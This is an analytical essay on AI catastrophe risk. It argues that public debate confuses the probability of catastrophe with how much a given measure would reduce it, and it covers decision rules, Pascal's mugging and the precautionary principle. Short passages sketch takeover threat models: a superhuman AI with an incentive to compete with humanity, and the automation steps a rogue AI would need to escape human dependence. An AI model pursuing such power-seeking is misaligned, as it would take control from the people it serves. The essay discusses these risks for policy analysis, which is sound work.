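# Confusing the Probability of AI Catastrophe with the Probability That an Intervention Averts It

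## The two probabilities and how they combine

Many researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by killing everyone or taking control of the future away from humanity. Public argument about this danger usually focuses on the probability of such a catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%.

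Deciding what to do also requires estimating how much of that probability a proposed measure would remove. The first number doesn't determine the second, because a likely danger may be beyond anyone's influence and an unlikely one may be easy to eliminate.

### An argument from 1%

*The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can with limited money and time), argues from a small probability. It claims that humanity will eventually build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody can be confident that this is more than a decade away, the essay argues, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. It also argues that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive superintelligence. Since we should not neglect credible near-term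 risks of that kind, it concludes, AI risk "warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures".

Even if every premise is true, none of them bears on whether any particular precaution would work. The 1% supports a measure that would have no effect as much as it supports an international treaty or a research grant. The author is writing for people who think the subject is not worth discussing, and leaves the form of the response to further discussion. A 1% probability may well be enough to show that the subject is worth discussing, but it can't show that a given measure is worth taking.

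(The essay's 1% is also the chance that the technology arrives, which is higher than the chance of catastrophe unless catastrophe is certain to follow. To be generous to the argument, take 1% as the probability of catastrophe itself.)

### The rule

Expected value is the usual tool for such choices. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10. Calculating the expected value of a precaution requires four quantities.

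The baseline risk, *p*, is the probability of AI catastrophe without the intervention. Effectiveness, *e*, is the share of the baseline risk that the intervention removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* is the cost of the intervention, which is incurred whether or not the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, and people disagree about which unit to use for human extinction.

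Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the remaining risk is *p*(1 − *e*), so the expected total is *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Subtract the second amount from the first and what is left is *peL* − *c*. The measure is therefore worth making when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

and the lowest baseline risk at which that holds, the break-even probability, is

*p*\* = *c* / (*eL*).

It is easy to define *p* incorrectly, because the p(doom) that a forecaster quotes normally allows for the precautions they expect the world to take. If the risk is 10% without some law and 5% with it, and the forecaster thinks the law has an even chance of passing, their p(doom) should be 7.5%, but the baseline risk for judging the law is 10%.

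Meteorologists have used a simpler version of the rule since the 1960s. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) describes a form in which protection prevents all the damage from bad weather, so *e* is 1 and the break-even probability is *c*/*L*, the "cost-loss ratio". Stephenson's example is a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, does damage of 1 if people are unprotected, and costs 0.1 a day to guard against. Over a thirty-day month, guarding every day costs 3 and never guarding costs 1 on average, so without a useful forecast it is better to take the damage.

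Some of the analogies that campaigners use for AI also assume full effectiveness. PauseAI, a group that wants AI development paused, asks readers of its page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* whether they would board a test flight if airplane engineers saw a 14% chance of a crash. Staying on the ground removes all of the passenger's own risk and only means missing a flight. With *e* at 1 and *c* that low, the 14% is enough to decide the question, but few measures against an AI catastrophe are guaranteed to work.

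### An example

Let the loss be $1 trillion and let the measure cost $1 billion, which is 0.1% of the loss. (Cost-benefit models of AI risk use real figures; these are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

If the measure would halve the risk, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.2%, so a 1% risk is five times what is needed to justify the spending. If it would remove only one hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability is 10%, and a 1% risk is ten times too small. If it would remove only 0.05% of the risk, the break-even probability is 200%, which is impossible, so the measure would be a waste of money even if catastrophe were certain.

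| Effectiveness | Break-even probability | Expected loss averted at 1% risk | Expected loss averted at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| 50% | 0.2% | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | 1% | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | 10% | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 0.05% | 200% | $5 million | $100 million |

The cost is $1 billion in every row. A reader who knows only that the risk is 1% can pick out the right column but not the row.

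It is often more convenient to turn the rule round and ask how well a measure would have to work. The break-even effectiveness is

*e*\* = *c* / (*pL*).

At a 1% risk, the $1 billion measure has to remove at least 10% of the danger. At a 20% risk it has to remove at least 0.5%, and at a 0.1% risk, all of it. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, also worked backward from cost when they assessed American security budgets after the attacks of September 2001. They used the same four quantities (the consequences of an attack, its likelihood, the degree to which a security measure reduces the risk, and the measure's cost) to calculate how many attacks, and of what size, the spending would have to avert to pay for itself. With this method, nobody has to know the effectiveness in advance, only judge whether the required figure is believable.

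Human extinction would be so bad that *c*/*L* is arguably far below 0.1%, which lowers both thresholds. If the loss were a thousand times larger, a 1% risk would require an effectiveness of only 0.01%. But *e* still matters, because a measure that does nothing has no benefit however large *L* is. And the more an argument relies on a huge *L* to make up for a tiny *p* × *e*, the more open it is to the charge of being a Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige someone to accept a real cost.

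The rule is also based only on averages, and some people would rather pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes. In Stephenson's simulation of the hazard above, the warning system with the lowest average loss gives false alarms on 8% of safe days, while the one that best limits losses in an unusually bad month gives them on 23%. A strong dislike of disaster is therefore a reason to pay more than *peL*, but only if the protection works, as it always does in Stephenson's model.

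### Relative and absolute risk reduction

"This would cut the risk by 50%" describes a relative risk reduction, *e*. The rule uses the absolute risk reduction, *p* × *e*, which is measured in percentage points. Halving a 1% risk removes 0.5 percentage points and halving a 20% risk removes 10, so the same relative reduction can produce benefits that differ twentyfold.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out which causal probability each kind of figure measures. They write about an exposure and a disease in epidemiology, but their results carry over if the exposure is going without the measure and the disease is the catastrophe. The relative figure is then the probability that the measure would have prevented a catastrophe, given that one has happened without it. This assumes that no hidden factor influences both the adoption of the measure and the catastrophe, and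 that the measure never causes a catastrophe itself. The relative figure is therefore suited to judging, after a catastrophe, whether the lack of the measure was to blame. Courts have often used a doubling of risk as their test of legal responsibility, which corresponds to an *e* of 50%. Someone deciding beforehand also has to allow for the futures in which no catastrophe was coming anyway, and multiplying by *p* does that.

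Absolute risk reduction is close to the probability of making a difference, which people find easier to picture. This is the chance that catastrophe would happen without a given act but does not happen with it. In any possible future, catastrophe happens with or without the act, happens in neither case, is averted by the act, or is caused by the act. The risk without the act is the chance that catastrophe happens either way plus the chance that the act averts it. The risk with the act is the chance that catastrophe happens either way plus the chance that the act causes it. The difference between these risks is the chance that the act averts catastrophe minus the chance that it causes it. Absolute risk reduction therefore equals the probability of making a difference if and only if the act has no chance of causing the catastrophe. Effectiveness is negative if the act is more likely to cause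 the catastrophe than to avert it.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) shows how widely a drug's risk reduction can differ from its chance of saving a patient. In one example, 10% of patients in a trial die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. The risk reduction is zero in both cases, but in the second the drug has a 10% chance of saving a patient's life. In a longer example, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among men and women alike. Adding data on how patients fare when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug shows that it has a 28% chance of saving a woman and no chance of killing her, but a 49% chance of saving a man and a 21% chance of killing him. The trial alone could not distinguish these cases. No trial is possible for a catastrophe that can happen only once,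 so the separate chances that an intervention averts it or causes it are a matter of judgement.

"Can never cause it" is also a stricter condition than it sounds. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider processes involving chance that no further knowledge would remove. There the condition holds only if, in every possible background state, either the measure makes safety certain or its absence makes disaster certain. On their account, if a measure is useless and a 10% risk depends only on luck, the outcomes with and without the measure are like two separate rolls of the dice. There is a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) that disaster strikes only without the measure, and a 9% chance that it strikes only with it. Quoting only the first 9% would make the useless measure look very effective. The risk reduction is zero, which is the right answer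 if causing a catastrophe is exactly as bad as averting one is good.

Some people reject that last condition. Watson and Beckers describe a dispute in medicine in which Mueller and Pearl want doctors to weigh the chance of harm separately, while the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend basing decisions on the average effect. The rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *c* follows Dawid and Senn's approach.

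### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have long had a separate place for *e* in their own method of comparing problems. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form the following year. It has three factors:

- scale (or importance): the good done for each percent of the problem solved
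- tractability: the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in the resources going to it
- neglectedness: the percent increase in resources that one extra dollar, or one extra person, represents

When the factors are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The forum's entry *Tractability* defines a problem's tractability as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve it. This definition doesn't depend on how likely or how bad the problem is.

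AI catastrophe fits the rule closely. *p* and *L* belong to scale, because solving the whole problem is worth *pL*. Tractability and neglectedness together determine how much effectiveness a given sum will buy. With the earlier $1 trillion loss and 1% risk, solving the whole problem is worth $10 billion, or $100 million for each 1% of the risk removed. If the world already spends $2 billion on the problem, another $1 billion is a 50% increase in resources. If that increase removes 1% of the risk, it buys $100 million of expected benefit, and the money would do more good elsewhere. If it removes 20%, with scale and neglectedness unchanged, it buys $2 billion.

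Critics of the 1% argument have attacked it at both places. One commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million. At that figure the $1 billion measure fails even if it works perfectly, so this is an objection about *p*. Another commenter doubts the 1% too, but adds that the case for AI safety work would fail even if it were granted, because most of the research has no measurable effect on the risk. That objection is about *e*, and no evidence that AI is dangerous can answer it. It needs evidence that the research works. (The commenter's own reason, that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet, is open to dispute, but it is at least a reason of the right kind.)

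People often quote *p* when the decision depends on *p* × *e*. This mistake is easy to make because a large *p* sounds like a reason to act, and it often is part of one. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, went straight from a 10% chance of human extinction to a list of things "we must do". Khanna (2026) wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes, certification of models before release, liability and compulsory insurance for AI agents, criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, oversight hearings, and protection for whistleblowers. He didn't estimate how far any of these would lower the 10%, though they might lower it a great deal. If one of them cost 0.1% of the loss, it would need to remove only a hundredth of the risk to be worth having. Whether it would do so depends on how certification or insurance would change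 what AI companies build.

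## The view that a small chance of catastrophe is enough

Many people jump from a percentage to a list of measures, as Khanna does, and some have defended this carefully. They hold that a 1% chance of catastrophe already justifies a serious effort at prevention, so there is little point in arguing whether the true figure is 5% or 50%.

### Nanda's argument

In *Post 45*, Neel Nanda (2022), who had recently joined Anthropic to work on AI safety, gave advice on how to introduce effective altruism to newcomers. He thought the usual introductions spent too long on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern, or the main concern, in deciding what to do. He argued that anyone who accepts two simpler claims has enough reason to accept most of what effective altruists recommend in practice. The claims are that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within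 his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance.

Nanda's case for the 1% starts from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible. Evolution produced it under tight constraints, so engineers can plausibly do better. He then argues that it is hard to give an AI system the right objective, and that a system with superhuman abilities, the capacity to plan and a good grasp of how power works might have an incentive to compete with humanity. He doesn't think any of this is certain. His own estimate is 10% to 20%, and he asks the reader to accept only 1%.

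The moral premises are just as modest. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a person can find that alarming without caring about unborn generations. Nanda also doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, which is the short answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging. He told one reader that he was much more skeptical of arguments that start from something like one in ten billion.

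Nanda raises the objection that the effort may turn out to have been unnecessary, but thinks it would be reasonable anyway. Effort is unnecessary if no catastrophe was coming, and *p* already accounts for that possibility. He doesn't discuss the case where effort is useless because a catastrophe was coming and nothing people did made a difference. He says in passing that reducing these risks is tractable, and later that it seems "much less tractable" if advanced AI comes from a method nobody has invented yet. The second remark deserves more attention than he gives it, because such futures make up part of his 1%, and by his own account work done today is less likely to help in them.

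*The basic argument for AI safety*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell (January 2026), has the same gap. Chappell wonders whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk are confident that it is negligible, or think we should ignore a risk that isn't negligible. He finds both positions unreasonable. Someone could also think that the risk is real but that the available precautions wouldn't reduce it. When a commenter said that most safety research has no measurable effect, Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about it to comment.

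He was much more willing to defend the 1%. He imagined someone at the end of history listing the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thinks it would be incredible to deny the present a place on that list. If each period were equally likely to be the one that led to superintelligence, ours would have a 1 in 100 chance. This is a reasonable way to roughly estimate the chance that a technology arrives, but no similar exercise would let us estimate what a research program or a law would achieve.

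### The argument in public

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2025 that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". He said the same of lesser catastrophes, such as the destruction of democracies. He made the remark in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism's *Final Destination*. Fortune (2025) also reported it, along with his launch of LawZero, a nonprofit that had $30 million to develop a safer kind of AI.

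Bengio's practical conclusion is more cautious than the slogan. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he again called a 1% chance of something going very badly unacceptable, and said people should therefore explore every promising way to solve the technical problems. That is sensible advice for someone who doesn't know which approach will work.

Others call for legislation. Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which has more than 29,000 signatures, demands that Congress pass binding federal law on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate on December 1 that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry". Like Nanda, he acknowledged that the precaution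 might be unnecessary but didn't consider whether it might fail.

That omission matters least for a ban, because superintelligence poses no risk if nobody anywhere builds it. But an act of Congress can't stop laboratories in other countries, so the effectiveness of Sanders's ban depends on how many of them would continue and how soon they would succeed.

Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued for drastic measures at similar odds. One commenter wrote that a 10% chance of a 10% chance of extinction within five years, or 1%, is more than enough reason to shut AI development down immediately. The post *AI pause can be the best course of action* makes the more qualified claim that a pause can be right even if the baseline risk is "only" 5%. A critic argued that even at 5% it would be better to wait until danger was close before advocating a pause, and the reply conceded that timing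 matters. Two people could accept the 5% figure and still disagree about a pause, because one taken too early might use up political support without removing much of the risk.

### Planes, bridges and restaurants

Much of this view's appeal comes from comparisons with everyday dangers. In September 2026, Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor", and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

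In this example, as in PauseAI's test flight, the effectiveness is 1 because the passenger can refuse to board. A patient can likewise avoid the danger of a drug by not taking it. Sanders told the Senate that any state would shut down a restaurant whose food made customers sick, and closing the restaurant ends the danger from its kitchen. In all these cases, the person deciding has an easy option that is certain to work.

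A reader of Nanda's post offered a more personal version. If your doctor told you that you had a 10% chance of catching COVID in the next wave and, because of your genes, a 10% chance of dying if you did, the reader argued, you would go to great lengths to avoid that 1% risk of death. The reader added that your chance of dying in an AI catastrophe or something like it is higher. But you can avoid a virus by staying at home, and nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe that way.

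A closer parallel is a passenger already in the air, on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A salesman offers parachutes, life jackets and lucky charms. The 10% is a reason to examine every item carefully, but the passenger can't use it to choose between them, because it is the same whichever item he is considering. If the salesman has only lucky charms, the passenger should buy nothing.

Nanda uses planes differently. He points out that even people who reject expected value calculations want bridges and planes to have "safety records far better than 0.1%". The comparison works well as an argument about the standard society should demand of builders, because a company that expects its product to have a 1% chance of killing everybody is far outside what we allow in any other industry. Aircraft engineers can meet their standard because they have learned from a century of crashes which precautions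 prevent them. AI developers have no such record for extinction. If they can't meet the standard, the remaining option is to keep the product off the market and lose everything useful it would have done, which is a much greater loss than a missed flight.

### The one percent doctrine

American counterterrorism provides a precedent for acting on a 1% risk. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney received intelligence in November 2001 about contacts between Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". According to Suskind, this rule guided much of what the administration did afterwards, including the invasion of Iraq.

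Treating a 1% risk as a certainty means replacing *p* = 0.01 with *p* = 1, which multiplies the apparent benefit of any response by a hundred. The earlier $1 billion measure had to remove 10% of a 1% risk to be worth its cost. Under Cheney's rule, it would have to remove only 0.1% of the risk. A government that followed the rule would approve measures costing up to a hundred times their expected benefit. It would still need to know *e*, because not every response would stop an attack that was certain to come. Under Mueller and Stewart's method of working backward from the cost of security spending, officials have to judge whether a measure reduces the risk enough to justify its cost, which Cheney's rule encourages them to skip.

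The rule also fails when the response is dangerous. If an invasion has a 1% chance of setting off a worse disaster, anyone who applies Cheney's rule consistently must treat that disaster as certain too, and the rule gives them no way to choose between the two disasters.

Most people who argue from a 1% risk of AI catastrophe don't go this far. Chappell insists on the difference between saying that something will happen and saying that it has a credible chance of happening, and his conclusion depends only on the second claim. The forum commenter who would shut everything down at 1% comes closer to Cheney's position. But someone could reach the same conclusion without inflating the risk, by assuming that a shutdown would work and have few downsides.

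### Why effectiveness goes unmentioned

The audience partly explains this. Chappell is writing for skeptics, and Nanda warns that newcomers may stop listening at each additional claim in an unfamiliar argument. For someone who thinks the risk is zero, *e* is irrelevant, so it makes sense to argue about *p* first.

Defenders also tend to believe that society could reduce the risk a good deal if it tried. Nanda opens with examples of how people have improved the world, including the eradication of smallpox and Norman Borlaug's high-yield wheat, which Nanda says saved over 250 million lives. Both efforts succeeded, and a reader who has them in mind will find it natural to assume that a big enough effort on AI would succeed too.

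Several readers of Nanda's post asked for more than that. One wrote that an important problem isn't enough and that people also need to be reasonably persuaded there is a good plan for lowering the 1%. The same reader added that people in the field disagree about whether most AI safety research reduces the danger at all, and that many think careless action would make things substantially worse. In this report's notation, they disagree about *e*, including whether it is positive.

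A reply in that discussion held that a 1% chance of extinction, from a problem that fewer than 500 people were working on, was "totally sufficient". The small number of people stands in for an estimate of effectiveness, since easy gains should remain if hardly anyone has tried. That is often a fair inference, but a problem can also attract few people because nobody knows how to solve it, and in that case another researcher may achieve as little as those already working on it.

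The other reason for leaving *e* out is that the stakes seem to make a precise figure unnecessary. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. A measure that removed only a thousandth of that risk would still be worth $100 per person, or about $34 billion for a country of 340 million people. By this standard, a measure could be much less effective than hoped and still be worth having.

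The margin is much narrower when the money could go to an excellent charity instead. One reader of Nanda's post supposed that $100 billion would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting seven generations of 8 billion people each, this comes to about $1,780 per life saved, against about $4,500 for a good malaria program. If only people alive today count, the cost rises to $12,500 per life and the malaria program is cheaper. Other readers thought $10 billion or less would buy the same reduction, which lowers that cost to $1,250 or less and makes the malaria program the more expensive option again. The comparison depends on the price of a given risk reduction and the number of people counted, and doesn't use Nanda's 1%. The readers were guessing at the price.

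### What a 1% risk can justify

The 1% argument does support finding out whether a measure works. Suppose again that the loss is $1 trillion, the risk is 1% and a measure costs $1 billion, but that the measure is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing. Buying it without knowing which has an expected net benefit of $1.5 billion, which is half of the $5 billion it would be worth if it worked, minus its cost. If a study could first show whether the measure works, the government would buy it only if it did, and the expected net benefit would rise to $2 billion before paying for the study. The study is therefore worth up to $500 million, although it doesn't reduce the risk by itself.

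If the risk were below 0.2%, the measure wouldn't be worth buying even if it worked, so there would be no point in paying to find out whether it did. Showing that the risk is at least 1% therefore supports Chappell's conclusion that AI risk warrants urgent investigation. The argument also supports cheap measures, because the effectiveness needed to break even falls in proportion to the cost. In this example, a reporting requirement that costs $10 million has to remove only 0.1% of the risk.

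A small chance of catastrophe doesn't support measures with large downsides in the same way, as Nanda came to acknowledge. A later critic of his post assumed a 2% risk of AI catastrophe, twice what Nanda asks for, and a ten-year pause in AI development that would halve it. The critic also assumed that AI would eventually prevent the roughly 68 million deaths that occur each year, so a ten-year delay would mean 680 million more deaths, or about 8.3% of the people now alive. The pause would reduce everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. On these assumptions, it does far more harm than good. So does a two-year pause that halves the risk, since that delay would mean the deaths of about 1.7% of the population.

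The critic's figures are easy to convert into thresholds. Measured in the lives of people now alive, a ten-year pause that halves the risk breaks even at a baseline risk of about 17%, and a two-year pause that halves it breaks even at just over 3%. At a 2% risk, the ten-year pause couldn't pay for itself even if it made AI perfectly safe. Nanda's own estimate of 10% to 20% lies on both sides of the ten-year threshold. (The cost is probably too high, because it credits AI with ending almost all death, and the benefit is too low for anyone who thinks that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive.)

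Nanda replied that most people do think extinction is worse than that. But he agreed that his argument isn't enough to justify a long pause for a small reduction in risk. He thought it did support much more investment in technical safety research, including his own work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. So two people can both accept the 1% and support funding the research, but disagree about the moratorium because they differ over the benefits and downsides of each measure.

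### The precautionary principle

People who want a more formal basis for acting on uncertain dangers often turn to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. *Taking AI risks seriously*, a post on a personal blog, applies it to AI, arguing that we should lean towards caution even if we don't fully understand the risk, because an AI takeover would do immense harm. Someone who warns of a danger has to show only that it is plausible and potentially catastrophic, while someone who claims a technology is safe has to prove it.

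The best-known official version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, is narrower. Governments adopted the declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, Principle 15 forbids governments to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". A measure that achieves nothing isn't cost-effective at any price, so a measure has to be effective to qualify. Applied to AI, Principle 15 would be a good answer to someone who wants proof of danger before doing anything, but it wouldn't show that any particular measure is cost-effective.

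Other versions of the precautionary principle don't require measures to be cost-effective. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete.

The philosopher Neil Manson found in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. If an activity might have a bad enough effect (the damage condition), and there is enough evidence linking the activity to the effect (the knowledge condition), then decision-makers should impose some remedy, such as a ban or a moratorium. Both conditions describe the danger, so unless someone adds a further condition, as the Rio Declaration does, the principle requires the remedy whether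 or not it would work.

Manson was especially critical of versions that require a ban whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. One can nearly always imagine a way for the ban itself to lead to catastrophe, in which case the principle forbids the ban too. Cheney's rule has the same problem, which also arises for AI. A moratorium in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead, or leave humanity without a technology it needs to stop an engineered pandemic. Neither outcome has to be likely for the principle to forbid the moratorium, because this version applies to any possible catastrophe.

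Daniel Steel, another philosopher, proposed a solution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution must be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. If a plausible mechanism is enough evidence to act against AI, then an equally plausible mechanism by which the moratorium causes a comparable disaster is enough to rule the moratorium out. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

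Steel's version doesn't require numerical probabilities, which is an advantage for a danger that has no track record. It still requires a judgement about effectiveness, because the cheapest precaution often does nothing, and comparing costs is only useful when the measures would reduce the danger by a similar amount. Suppose a moratorium and a program of safety inspections both pass the consistency test, and the inspections are cheaper. Steel's efficiency requirement favors the inspections if they would remove about as much of the risk as the moratorium. If they would remove only a tenth as much, the requirement doesn't settle the choice, and someone has to decide whether the moratorium's extra protection is worth the extra cost.

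## The view that the argument is a Pascal's mugging

Some critics think that people who argue from a small chance of AI catastrophe have fallen for an old trick, in which someone describes a disaster so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern, then asks for money or new laws. These critics call this a Pascal's wager or a Pascal's mugging, often without distinguishing the two.

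### From the wager to the mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal put forward his wager in the *Pensées* (1670). Believers gain an eternity in heaven if God exists and lose only some earthly pleasures if he doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely God's existence is. The New Republic quotes Denis Diderot's reply: "An imam could say just the same." Many possible gods promise eternal rewards, perhaps including one who admits only atheists to heaven. If all the rewards are infinite, expected value gives no way to choose between them.

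Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a version of Pascal's wager that doesn't need infinity in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

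The threat is extremely unlikely, but the number of threatened victims can more than make up for that. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit of information needed to describe it. A magician from outside the universe takes many bits to describe, but 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very few, so the stranger can make the number of victims grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky pointed out that multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1 would still leave a number of about the same size.

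Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal hands it over because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

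By then Pascal has little choice, because he has agreed that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit, and has given the same probability to every promise, however large. The mugger then only has to pick a big enough number. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal is more careful. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000. If his probabilities always fell faster than the promises grew, no promise would be worth the wallet.

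Nearly everyone thinks Pascal should keep his money. Anybody can make the same offer without evidence, and someone who pays the first mugger has the same reason to pay the next. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", but he didn't claim to know what was wrong with the reasoning. He worried that, although a person would dismiss the mugger, an AI that strictly maximized expected value might let the tiny probability override everything else.

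Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a solution that preserves expected value reasoning. The mugger points to the remote possibility that paying will bring Pascal quadrillions of happy days. It is just as possible that refusing will bring them, for instance because another visitor from the mugger's dimension rewards people who refuse. Pascal has no reason to think either more likely, so the two possibilities cancel and only the loss of his wallet remains. This "many muggers" answer is the finite counterpart of Diderot's. Yudkowsky had doubted that such possibilities would cancel exactly, and with stakes this large the slightest imbalance would determine whether Pascal should pay. Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's offer is no evidence that paying will bring the reward, since someone with unlimited powers would have little need for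 a wallet. They also argue that a probability should not be ignored just because it is tiny. For example, a single car journey has only a slight chance of making climate change worse, but it has an even slighter chance of making it better, so the harm counts.

### The critics' case

Most people who compare AI risk to Pascal's wager want to discredit the argument, but some don't mean the comparison as a criticism. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* asks how likely AI must be to destroy humanity before the danger outweighs the benefits, and looks to Pascal for an answer.

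The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who insisted that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to take precautions. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow (2026) called this "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager" and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" The world has spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI without creating a superintelligence, and believers can always answer that it will take a little more spending.

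This is a fair challenge to anyone who can't say what evidence would change their mind. But the $1.4 trillion was spent on building AI, not on Bengio's precautions. Doctorow likes one of those precautions, an international consortium to develop AI as a public good. He thinks corporations are the real menace and wants publicly owned digital infrastructure to escape them, and he proposes that he and Bengio start with that infrastructure. If a measure's other benefits are worth at least what it costs, the two men don't have to agree about the probability of catastrophe to support it.

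Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) make a fuller case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle wipe out humanity, but consider it "an extremely unlikely scenario". AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. It would need fully automated mines, factories and shipping before it could do without us, and Richards and colleagues think each step towards this automation would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

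They then ask whether we have a duty to address the danger, however unlikely it is, because extinction would be so bad. They compare this reasoning to the wager and object that it ends reasoned debate. Once someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, it outweighs every other problem, whatever the probabilities. Governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers, so attention to extinction would draw attention away from surveillance, lost jobs and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.

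The objection to infinite losses is a good one. In the rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, an infinite *L* would justify any measure with the slightest effect, whatever its cost, and would leave no way to choose between a good measure and a nearly useless one. But the argument for AI safety doesn't require an infinite *L*. In his version, Neel Nanda counts only the 8 billion people now alive.

Richards and colleagues also argue that people who took the wager seriously would want to halt all AI research, or even bomb data centers. They note that most AI researchers want neither, and infer that these researchers don't really think extinction is likely. That doesn't follow, because someone could put the risk at 10% and still oppose bombing data centers because it would kill people, might start a war and probably wouldn't stop AI for long.

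Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, raise a different worry in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which is that the published figures for AI risk have no basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI, and there is no theory for calculating its probability. They call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in areas such as geopolitics) gave 0.38%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence but says experts' guesses may be the best evidence available.

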